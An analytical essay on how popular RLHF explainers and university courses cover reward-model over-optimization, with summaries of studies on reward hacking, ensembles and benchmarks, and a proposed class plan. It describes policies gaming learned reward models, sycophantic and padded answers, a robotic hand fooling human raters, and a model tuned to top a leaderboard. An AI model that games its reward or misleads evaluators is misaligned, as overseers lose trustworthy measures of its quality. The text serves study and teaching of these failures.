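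Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) presents an alternative that needs less, a single reward model with three output layers that each give a score. With ordinary PPO, the gold score rose and then fell, as before. The model with three output layers reduced this problem about as well as three separate models did, and it was trained on one pass through the data, while each separate model was trained on three.

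These results are encouraging, but all of them use another reward model as the judge. An ensemble also can't correct a mistake that all its members share. If all three learned from the same labelers that longer recipes are better, even the lowest of their scores will be high for a twenty-paragraph recipe. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly summarizes this line of work as showing that ensembles make reward models more robust but leave exploitable blind spots.

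### New comparisons, and more of them

Another approach is to keep collecting human comparisons and retraining the reward model on them, a loop that OpenAI's three-step diagram leaves out. Bai and colleagues used this loop to collect comparisons of high-scoring answers, which were rare in the training data for their earlier reward models. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike, they collected comparisons of answers from several versions of the policy at once.

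Gao and colleagues calculated how much such repetition should raise the gold score if their curve applies afresh in each round. Splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final score. With the invented reinforcement learning coefficients, a single run to d = 3 gains 1.35, and two rounds of 1.5 gain 2.39 in total. The calculation, which they didn't test, assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that distances add up. Repetition also doesn't reduce the share of the score that is noise.

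Collecting more comparisons of the same kind has sharply diminishing returns, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They start from a simple picture in which improving a model means picking good answers from a large pool whose quality follows a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest, so nobody can use them to do better than the best of those 2M. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves only very slowly as the number of draws grows. Roughly, the gain that people can achieve is proportional to

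√(the smaller of log M and K)

where K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. If K is the smaller, the policy could safely move further. If log M is the smaller, the data has run out, and moving further risks over-optimization. The budget for KL divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of this formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely. Over that range, 500 times as much data raises √(log M) by only about 40%, and another 500-fold increase would add about 22%. The slow growth is more certain than the exact shape of the curve, because a curve based on log M alone fitted almost as well and, for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, slightly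 better. They used no human labels and trained no policies, but picked or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so it is still unknown whether the same limit applies to PPO.

Dropping the reward model, as DPO does, doesn't solve the problem either. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rafailov and others that found the same rise and fall in such methods. Lambert considers over-optimization unavoidable in RLHF because the reward always comes from a learned model of what people want.

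### Reward models in 2026

Reward models that anyone can download still have large gaps. *HARVE* (2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a test that pairs a good answer with one altered to exploit a typical weakness. Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average. Some did much worse on particular tricks. On "hedge stripping", which presumably means removing a good answer's expressions of uncertainty, a 3-billion-parameter model got only 21% of pairs right and an 8-billion-parameter model got 40%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic's question about presidential elections exposed the same weakness in 2022.

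The largest of the eight models did worse on most categories than several much smaller ones. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that larger reward models are more robust, because Gao's team and Anthropic each compared models of one family trained on the same data, while these eight come from five families with different training data. But parameter count is a poor guide for someone choosing a reward model to download. Stiennon's team had seen a hint of this in 2020, when its larger reward model made fewer errors on the added "What should I do?" but more on a title repeated twice.

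## What each post says and omits about reward-model failure

In 2020, OpenAI published the Reddit summaries that got worse as their scores rose. Gao's curves came out in October 2022, two months before the first of the four main posts. So every author could have told readers that the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and that the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They could also have said that researchers had measured answers getting worse while their scores kept rising, and that the KL penalty, the usual remedy, has limits.

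In the table, "yes" means the author states the point outright, and "partly" means the author only hints at it. The table includes Ramponi's two later articles because his first post now links to one of them for RLHF's limitations, and the other has the clearest sentence on the subject.

| Post | Reward model is a proxy | Policy exploits its mistakes | Quality falls as score rises | Measured result | Remedy and its limits | Fairest verdict |
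|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | no | yes | partly | paper listed, result not given | KL penalty, no limits | mentioned without weight |
| AssemblyAI, December 2022 | partly | yes | partly | link to examples | KL penalty, link on limits | mentioned with some weight |
| Huyen | partly | yes | partly | no | KL penalty, no limits | mentioned without weight |
| Ramponi, May 2023 | no | partly | yes | no | wrong remedy | mentioned without weight |
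| Ramponi, August 2023 | partly | no | no | no | no | left out |
| Raschka | no | no | no | no | no | left out |

### Gibberish and mistaken scores

The Hugging Face post gives the problem one sentence, which says that without the KL penalty the policy can produce gibberish that "fools the reward model". That is true, but gibberish is the easiest failure to notice. The over-optimized summaries of Reddit posts still conveyed the gist, and OpenAI complained that ChatGPT was too wordy. Someone who has learned to look out for gibberish may take a fluent, padded answer as a sign that the training went well.

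The post's discussion of limitations draws attention away from the reward model. It says RLHF is "only as good as the quality of its human annotations", then discusses what annotations cost and how often labelers disagree. But better annotations wouldn't be enough, since the policies in Gao's experiment still over-optimized even though their labels came from a gold model that never contradicted itself. The improvements the post suggests are mostly better reinforcement learning algorithms, but an algorithm that raises the score faster could also sooner reach the point where quality starts to fall. The post mentions the reward model here only because scoring every answer with it takes a lot of computation.

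The post's reading list includes all three papers in which OpenAI and Anthropic documented over-optimization. Gao's paper is eighth of thirteen on the list of key papers, with a note that it studies "the scaling properties of the learned preference model". A student would reasonably expect it to be about how reward models improve with size, but that is only half of what it covers. The post uses "reward hacking", a common name for exploiting flaws in a reward, once, in describing a software library, and doesn't explain it.

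Lambert, the post's first author, has since given the problem much more weight. In the RLHF Book he calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". By the end of 2023 he had also co-written a paper on the history and risks of RLHF, which the RLHF Book lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* uses for its first half.

Huyen explains that the reward model may score unfamiliar answers far too highly, which is also Gao's main explanation for the fall in quality. Huyen doesn't explain how training turns rare mistakes into common ones. Suppose one answer in 10,000 gets a very high score by mistake. A person asking the SFT model a few questions would almost certainly not see one. But InstructGPT's policy generated 256,000 answers during training, so about 26 would be scored this way, and each time PPO would make similar answers more likely.

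She also comes close to calling the reward model a proxy when she says that no single formula can capture human preferences. The word "proxy" appears only in a side note, where she quotes OpenAI's 2017 explanation of why it wanted to learn from human comparisons. OpenAI warned that a simple proxy for a complex goal can lead to dangerous behavior. It meant goals that programmers write by hand, and it offered learning from comparisons as the solution, so a reader could easily conclude that RLHF has no proxy problem.

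### The section Huyen cut

Huyen ends her post by saying that she had written a section on RLHF's limitations but saved it for another post because this one had become too long. Her examples of what it covered are biases in human preference, the challenge of evaluation, and data ownership. They don't include over-optimization, so including the section might not have changed her row in the table.

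Huyen covered some of the missing material that August in *Open challenges in LLM research* (2023). Learning from human preference is eighth on her list of ten research directions, and she calls RLHF "cool but kinda hacky". She asks how to represent preferences mathematically, what human preference is, and whose preferences should count. She notes that InstructGPT had no labelers over 65, and that 201 of the 222 respondents to a survey for OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that collected conversations, identified as male.

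This covers the biases, but not who owns the preference data, how to evaluate a model trained with RLHF, or exploitation of the reward model. Huyen suggests that learning from preferences may be more of a policy problem than a technical one. That makes sense for the question of whose preferences count. But even if everybody agreed on whose preferences to use, the model being trained could still exploit a reward model trained on them.

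Her later book, *AI Engineering*, returns to RLHF in a section titled *Post-Training* in an unofficial online copy. She writes more about labelers there, and reports that a Llama 2 researcher told her each comparison cost $3.50, compared with $25 for a written answer. She also drops her earlier claim that a reward model should be at least as powerful as the model it scores, noting that a weak model can judge a stronger one.

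This section covers less about reward-model failure than her 2023 post. It leaves out the KL penalty and the explanation of mistaken scores. She says that training aims for answers with the maximum score, but doesn't explain why anyone would want to stop short of it. She also describes companies that skip reinforcement learning and pick the answer their reward model scores highest. This method, best-of-n sampling, also over-optimizes if n is large enough.

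### AssemblyAI's three accounts

Ramponi's December 2022 post for AssemblyAI has the fullest treatment of the four. His list of shortcomings ends with a paragraph on "wireheading-type issues", where he writes that a model can learn to manipulate its reward system, which leads to an "over optimized policy" that repeats patterns the reward model happens to score highly. He links to examples in an OpenAI paper, probably the eight summaries with "pls halp" in them. He also calls the KL penalty a patch and links to a preprint on the limitations of the approach. None of the other main posts suggests that the penalty has limitations.

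"Wireheading" is a misleading name for over-optimization. The term comes from experiments in which animals stimulated the pleasure centers of their own brains through a wire, and in AI it usually means tampering with the reward signal. InstructGPT's policy could only write answers, not alter their scores, and PPO reinforced the answers that the reward model scored too highly. Securing the reward model against tampering would therefore do nothing to prevent over-optimization.

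Ramponi says the patterns score highly "for some unknown reason", but OpenAI had already found some of the reasons. For example, one reward model scored summaries higher if they included a request for advice. Ramponi also asks whether rewording the prompt would change a reward model's rankings, and says there seem to be no experiments on this. He is the only one of the four to suggest testing the reward model. But the policy can change only the answer, not the prompt, so Stiennon's tests, which altered the summaries, are more relevant to over-optimization.

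Early in the post, Ramponi explains well how a program can be trained on a proxy for what people want, but he doesn't mention that RLHF also does this when it trains on the reward model's score. His example is a program that learns to tell sparrows from robins. Its developers want accuracy, but they train it to reduce a related number called log loss, and it can do well on that number while still mislabeling birds. He uses this to show that predicting the next word isn't what GPT-3's users want, and then presents RLHF as the remedy.

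Ramponi's May 2023 article has the clearest sentence on over-optimization in any of these posts. He writes that the policy may start to prefer actions that lower its performance on the real task "despite a high reward score". He then says that PPO prevents this by limiting how far each update can move the policy, but small updates can add up. Gao's team ran PPO with these limits, in most runs without a KL penalty, and the policies still over-optimized.

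AssemblyAI's first post now refers readers to Ramponi's August article for up-to-date information on RLHF's limitations. Although that article is titled as an explanation of how things may go wrong, it doesn't mention exploiting the reward model. Readers who follow the link and skip the first post's older list will miss the subject.

Ramponi's August article does discuss hallucination, the loss of variety in a model's answers, gender stereotypes in translation, and the difficulty of judging truthfulness. One of his examples comes close to illustrating Goodhart's law. Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on extreme, unmoderated conversations, and its score on TruthfulQA went up significantly. Ramponi uses this to show that objective tests can't simply replace human evaluators, but he doesn't discuss what happens when a flawed score becomes the target of training.

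He also repeats his complaint that nobody had compared RLHF with spending the same labor on writing demonstrations. He offers LIMA, which Meta trained on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, as a first step. LIMA did well in human evaluations, even against GPT-4 and Google's Bard. But this isn't the comparison he asked for, because those models differ from LIMA in much more than their use of RLHF.

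The article compares RLHF with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In Go, the rules determine who wins, so a program can't win by exploiting scoring errors. In RLHF, a learned model scores the policy and makes mistakes, so the comparison hides the weakness that leads to over-optimization.

### Raschka and Wolfe

Raschka doesn't discuss over-optimization, and he mentions the KL penalty only in his reading list. He describes how Meta updated Llama 2's reward models as new errors appeared, but doesn't say that this is a known remedy for over-optimization. He also presents the higher scores of the answers picked by Meta's rejection sampling as a difference from PPO, without mentioning that those scores could be reward-model errors.

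Wolfe's longer article, *The Story of RLHF*, describes the summarization paper in detail, including its data, model sizes and human ratings, but leaves out the finding that heavy optimization made the summaries worse. He calls reward models "surprisingly accurate" and says they can be used to train the policy and to evaluate a model's answers, but he doesn't warn against using the same reward model for both. A team that did so would see the scores keep rising after the answers had started to get worse, and might release the wrong version.

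### What the critics had published

In July 2023, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted RLHF's problems by where they arise. They call a problem "tractable" if better methods could address it within RLHF, and "fundamental" if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They admit that the line between the two is soft. Their list contains 23 problems:

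| Source of the problem | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Policy | 4 | 2 |
| Training the reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 |

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classifies only one reward-model problem as tractable, which is that reward models are difficult and expensive to evaluate. Two of the problems it classifies as fundamental are that one person's values are hard to express as a reward function and that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society. Huyen's post and AssemblyAI's first post discuss versions of these two problems.

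The other two fundamental problems explain over-optimization. Many different scoring rules can fit the same comparisons, so a reward model can learn a bad rule even from correct labels. Strong optimization against an imperfect measure also tends to make results worse by the standard people care about. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that such failures should be expected by default under mild conditions, and a study in which more capable agents were more likely to exploit their rewards. Gao's team saw almost no difference between its two policy sizes, so it is unclear how far the study's finding applies to language models.

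The survey also shows why Huyen's question about representing preferences matters. A comparison records which answer won, but not by how much. Suppose labelers always value recipe A at 1. Recipe B is worth 10, but labelers recognize this only 40% of the time and otherwise value it at 0. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score A higher, even though labelers value B at 4 on average.

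None of the explainer posts clearly distinguishes fooling the reward model from fooling the people who train it. In their survey, Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robotic hand was trained to grasp an object using the judgments of people watching flat images. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewers, which looked the same on screen as reaching for it. A reward model trained on those judgments could copy them perfectly and still reward the wrong behavior. Casper and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

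By this classification, Ramponi's August article emphasizes the wrong problem. It suggests that jailbreaks, prompts that trick a finished model into breaking its rules, might make alignment through RLHF theoretically impossible. Casper and colleagues list jailbreaks as tractable and the reward-model failures he omits as fundamental. Jailbreaks probably got more attention because anyone could try one on ChatGPT in 2023.

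Critics had been debating RLHF on online forums since early 2023. Paul Christiano, a co-author of OpenAI's summarization and InstructGPT papers, defended RLHF research against the charge that it had done more harm than good. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie posted a compendium of RLHF's problems and later became one of the survey's 32 authors. Huyen could have used these posts, but they came too late for the first versions of the Hugging Face and AssemblyAI explainers. The survey came out after Huyen's post and at most a few weeks before Ramponi's August article. Among the writers of the four main posts, only Raschka clearly had time to read it.

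### In the posts' defense

Most of the posts were written to explain how RLHF works, not to assess it. Huyen promises to answer how and why it works, and Raschka wants to explain its "central idea and importance". The writers also had no convenient summary of the problems to draw on until July 2023, when Casper and colleagues published one and said there had been little public work of this kind.

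This is a reasonable excuse for leaving out Gao's formulas or the debate about ensembles. It is less convincing for over-optimization itself, because preventing it is the main reason for the KL penalty. Hugging Face's writers and Huyen evidently saw this, since both give this reason for the penalty. Hugging Face's choice of example is easier to forgive because the survey, written to expose RLHF's flaws, also mentions nonsensical text as the result of leaving out the penalty.

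The posts also acknowledge open questions and link to the research. Hugging Face's writers say that nobody has thoroughly explored the design choices in RLHF, and that the method has clear limitations. But a student can't learn from such a general warning that more training can make the answers worse. The links help only readers who know what to look for, and Hugging Face's reading-list note on Gao's paper doesn't explain that. Somebody added Llama 2 to the list after July 2023 and could have fixed the note then.

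Hugging Face and Huyen both identify the danger of over-optimization, so it would be unfair to say they left it out, but a reader would come away thinking that the KL penalty prevents it. AssemblyAI's first post deserves more credit because Ramponi presents over-optimization as a shortcoming of the method and the penalty as only a partial fix.

The defense is weakest for Ramponi's August article and for Raschka's. Ramponi set out to cover RLHF's limitations and had already written about this limitation twice. Raschka can fairly say that PPO's details were beyond his scope, but he also tells readers that the evidence shows RLHF is worth the effort. To judge that claim, they need to know that too much RLHF training can make a model worse.

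## Assigning the posts in a course

Anyone who finds one of these posts on their own gets its errors along with its explanations. In a course, the lecturer may correct those errors or repeat them on the slides.

### How the posts entered teaching

Lambert and Dmitry Ustalov taught a tutorial on RLHF at the International Conference on Machine Learning on 24 July 2023. Ustalov, from the data-labeling company Toloka, covered human annotation, and Lambert covered the technical side. The Hugging Face post, published seven months earlier, started with pretraining, but Lambert now started with a base model that could follow instructions. He also said that reward models often agree with people on only 65% to 75% of comparisons, a figure the post lacks. He still explained the KL penalty as a way to stop the policy from getting high scores from the reward model with gibberish.

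Yang's slides for the Stanford course CS329X have no date, but they link to a 2023 lecture, so she probably made them that year or later. She credits Lambert's post and follows it closely. She uses Hugging Face's three phases rather than OpenAI's: pretraining, reward-model training and reinforcement learning, with supervised fine-tuning as an optional extra. She repeats the line about gibberish and adds that chatbots also earn rewards for sounding authoritative and helpful whether or not they are right, which is harder to spot. Another lecture that seems to come from the same course, Stanford's *Lecture3 human preferences*, sets aside 15 minutes for RLHF, 15 for DPO and other methods, and 5 for the limitations of human feedback.

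Cho's notes for the University of Southern California's course CS662, dated 16 October 2023, are the clearest case of reuse. He says in his acknowledgments that he "heavily referenced" Huyen's post and those by Hugging Face and Argilla. He took two diagrams from Hugging Face and two blocks of math from Huyen. He also uses the same sample from the Anthropic dataset as Huyen and, like her, remarks that he would have preferred the losing answer.

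Cho also improved on his sources by explaining that Meta retrained Llama 2's reward models in each round because a reward model can't reliably score answers unlike those it was trained on. Neither post makes that connection. But he repeats Huyen's claim that RLHF worsens hallucination without saying which models she was comparing.

### BlueDot's pairing

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, uses the Hugging Face post in its alignment course. A podcast directory dates BlueDot's 22-minute audio version to 19 July 2024. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* allows 2 hours and 20 minutes for four core resources:

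- a video, *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*
- Hugging Face's post
- Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, a method that replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from a model following written principles
- the survey of RLHF's problems by Casper and colleagues

Huyen's post is twelfth on a list of 13 optional readings.

The video is about an accident at OpenAI in 2019. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so GPT-2 learned to write the sexually explicit text that labelers had been told to rate lowest. The text stayed fluent because the KL penalty still worked. The video calls the two influences on the model a "values coach" and a "coherence coach". In its reading note, BlueDot asks students to find the matching parts in Hugging Face's post, which are the reward model and the KL penalty.

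This is a good exercise because it makes students look for the purpose of each part. The accident also shows that a KL penalty can keep text readable while the reward pushes the policy in entirely the wrong direction, which the post doesn't teach. But the reward was wrong from the first step, so students don't see how a reward can help at first and do harm later.

The coach metaphors are also misleading. The KL penalty only measures drift, so it can't distinguish a coherent answer from an incoherent one. "Values coach" is worse because it suggests that the reward model has the values people want the policy to learn, when it only predicts labelers' choices.

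Assigning the survey as a core reading largely makes up for the post's thin treatment of reward-model failure. OpenAI's summarization work, which includes an early measurement of that failure, is optional, and Gao's paper isn't on the list. Students who use the podcast can ignore the description of the survey's episode, BlueDot Impact's *Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because it describes the Constitutional AI paper instead, including which sections to read if short of time.

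### Two sets of slides from 2026

The three steps were still in use in 2026. Lai-Man Po, who teaches a deep learning course at City University of Hong Kong, presents a "Three-Step Blueprint" of pretraining, instruction alignment and preference alignment. He later splits the third step into 3.1, the reward model, and 3.2, policy optimization. Huyen numbers her phases the same way, but he doesn't credit her and could easily have arrived at it himself.

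Po covers reward-model failure better than most of the 2022–2023 posts. He warns that a model trained to maximize reward will exploit the reward model with unnatural, sycophantic or gibberish text. Sycophantic text is an important addition because users may like it. But he also says that the KL penalty prevents "catastrophic over-optimization". Gao's experiments support the weaker claim that the penalty reduces how far the policy drifts.

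*Alignment & RLHF*, a set of slides by Aggarwal, Turc and colleagues for a spring 2026 course at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, organizes the method around human feedback, the reward model and reinforcement learning. The slides call the reward model a proxy for human preferences and say it has to keep working as the policy improves and its answers score higher. That requirement is close to the main explanation for over-optimization. However, the slides offer the KL penalty as the way to reduce reward hacking and, like Hugging Face's post, name the pretrained model as the penalty's reference instead of the SFT model.

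They also explain that OpenAI selected labelers partly for their agreement with its researchers, and follow this with a useful question for students: "Can You see an Issue?" Neither set of slides discusses a measured case of answers getting worse while their scores rose.

### What readers remember

This reuse shows that lecturers found the posts and the diagram convenient, but not that students remembered them. A lecturer could also have taken a slide with three steps from the InstructGPT paper rather than an explainer post. Yang's slides are better evidence of the post's influence because they credit it and share its unusual grouping.

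In *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course*, a blog post from January 2025, a participant reproduces Hugging Face's diagram and correctly matches the KL penalty to the coherence coach. The participant then writes that the original model also generates a response, which the training compares with the policy's. Hugging Face's note under the diagram warns about this mistake. Cho used the same diagram and described the frozen original model's role correctly.

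The participant also says the reward model "knows what we like and dislike", although the same write-up mentions that the policy can game the reward model by producing gibberish. So a reader can know that reward hacking happens and still describe the reward model as if its scores were the goal. This is only one person's account, so it can't show how common either mistake is.

There doesn't seem to be any study of what people retain from these posts, but a lecturer could run one fairly easily. Half the class would read Hugging Face's post and the other half Huyen's, and a month later everyone would draw the pipeline from memory. Since the two posts number the steps differently, the drawings would show whether students remembered the version they read. The lecturer could also ask what happens if training continues for too long, to test whether students had learned more than the sequence of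 steps.

### What Lambert teaches now

Lambert registered the website for his RLHF Book in May 2024 and drafted the first chapters that August. He added material on over-optimization in early 2025 and launched a course with video lectures in March 2026. The 312-page printed edition followed in July 2026, but the book is also free online.

Lambert still begins with the three steps, but he now presents them as history. In *Lecture 1*, he says the process in InstructGPT's figure was the standard approach "for a few years", and Manning's summary of the first chapter calls the three-stage process "early". The lecture also has a slide on over-optimization that lists wordiness, sycophancy and needless refusals as symptoms, whereas his 2022 post mentions only gibberish.

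Lambert's *Lecture 9*, later in the course, is devoted to the subject. It opens with the sycophantic GPT-4o update and then distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting, which none of the four main posts does. Lambert concludes that over-optimization is a problem of measurement rather than generalization, because an over-optimized policy, unlike an overfitted model, earns high scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer track what users want.

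That is a useful rule for the policy, but it can hide a failure in the reward model. A reward model that was trained on short recipes and overrates very long ones has failed to generalize. Later in the lecture, Lambert lists a reward model that overfits its own data among the causes.

He also says that optimizing a proxy hard enough "always breaks it", a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Some ensembles of reward models showed no decline in best-of-n tests, even with thousands of answers per prompt.

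The lecture's second half has a good example of a quality check that became a target. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between two models' answers. An experimental version that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji had earned that rank. The version Meta released ranked far lower. *Lecture 10* then covers the KL penalty and what happens without it.

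This course isn't a simple replacement for the posts, because someone teaching a single class to a mixed group still needs something shorter. Lambert (2026), in *Post-training course*, says he designed it roughly for new master's and PhD students in AI. The announcement of the printed book, Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, says it suits people who have finished a computer science degree and puts the course at 12 hours.

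### A plan for one class

The plan below is based on the errors and omissions found in the posts. Nobody has tested it on students.

Huyen's post is the best choice for most groups, because beginners can skip the math and she identifies the frozen model correctly. The others suit narrower audiences. Instructors should include the corrections for whichever post they assign.

| Post | Best audience | Corrections to hand out |
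|---|---|---|
| Huyen | mixed groups | The reward model trained on about 33,000 prompts, not 50,000. Agreement of 73% between two labelers doesn't mean that seven people in ten agree. |
| Hugging Face | students who have trained a model | OpenAI's step 1 is supervised fine-tuning, and the frozen model is the SFT model. The reward model learns directly from pairs, without Elo ratings. |
| AssemblyAI, December 2022 | groups interested in criticism of RLHF | The details describe InstructGPT, not ChatGPT. The reward model scores one answer at a time. |
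| Raschka | students who know the basics and want to compare Llama 2 | Scores aren't limited to the range from 0 to 1. The PPO step also needs a frozen model and a KL penalty. |

Every handout should also explain that the reward model's score can keep rising while the answers get worse, and that the KL penalty limits the policy's drift without correcting the score.

In class, students can start by adding what is missing from OpenAI's three panels. The result should look something like this:

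```
pretrained model
       |
       v
supervised fine-tuning --> frozen copy --> KL penalty
       |                                         |
       v                                         v
    policy --> comparisons --> reward model --> PPO --> new policy
       ^                                                    |
       |                                                    v
       +---------- if the answers improved ---------- quality check
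```

For the quality check, people compare answers from the old and new policies without seeing the scores. They shouldn't be the labelers who supplied the comparisons, who may share the reward model's biases. In their 2023 tutorial, Lambert and Ustalov put the cost of human evaluation at about $5 per comparison. At that price, 400 comparisons would cost $2,000 and measure a preference to within about five percentage points. A language model would make the same comparisons for less than $4, but it has its own biases, such as favoring an answer because of its position. Llama 4's leaderboard result is a good reason not to train a model specifically to do well on the check.

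The numerical exercise uses invented figures for pizza recipes. Labelers compared only recipes of one to three paragraphs and always preferred the longer one. The reward model learned to add two points for every paragraph. The SFT model usually writes two paragraphs. The last column gives the log ratio needed for the policy to write each length regularly.

| Paragraphs | Real quality | Score | Log ratio |
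|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 9 |
| 6 | 0 | 15 | 16 |

Students calculate the score minus β times the log ratio, and find which length gives the highest result when β is 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The best lengths are two, three, four and six paragraphs, respectively. As β falls, the chosen recipe's score rises from 7 to 9, 11 and 15, while its real quality rises from 8 to 9, then falls to 8 and then to 0.

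Then the teacher hides the quality column and asks which β to use. Based on the scores alone, 0.25 looks best, but it is the worst choice. More test comparisons of short recipes wouldn't help, because the reward model gets all of those right. The only way to find the best β is to have people judge the recipes that each setting produces.

For the critical reading, students need to read only the part on reward models in the survey by Casper and colleagues. They should mark which of the problems described there are also mentioned in the assigned post, and decide for each problem whether better labels would fix it. In the recipe exercise, for instance, the labels were all correct, but none covered a long recipe.

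One question can show whether a student takes the reward for the goal. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9 plan* (2026) suggests opening the lecture by asking why a model is getting worse while its reward-model score keeps climbing. That is a good way to start a discussion, but it tells students that the model is getting worse. A better test leaves this out:

*The same reward model gives policy A an average score of 6.1 and policy B an average of 7.4. Which one should the company release?*

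The right answer is that nobody can tell which policy is better until people have compared the two policies' responses. A student who picks B because of its score has mistaken the reward for the goal. A student who asks for a larger set of test prompts is worried about overfitting but still trusts the score. Asking the question before and after the class would show whether the class had changed anyone's mind.
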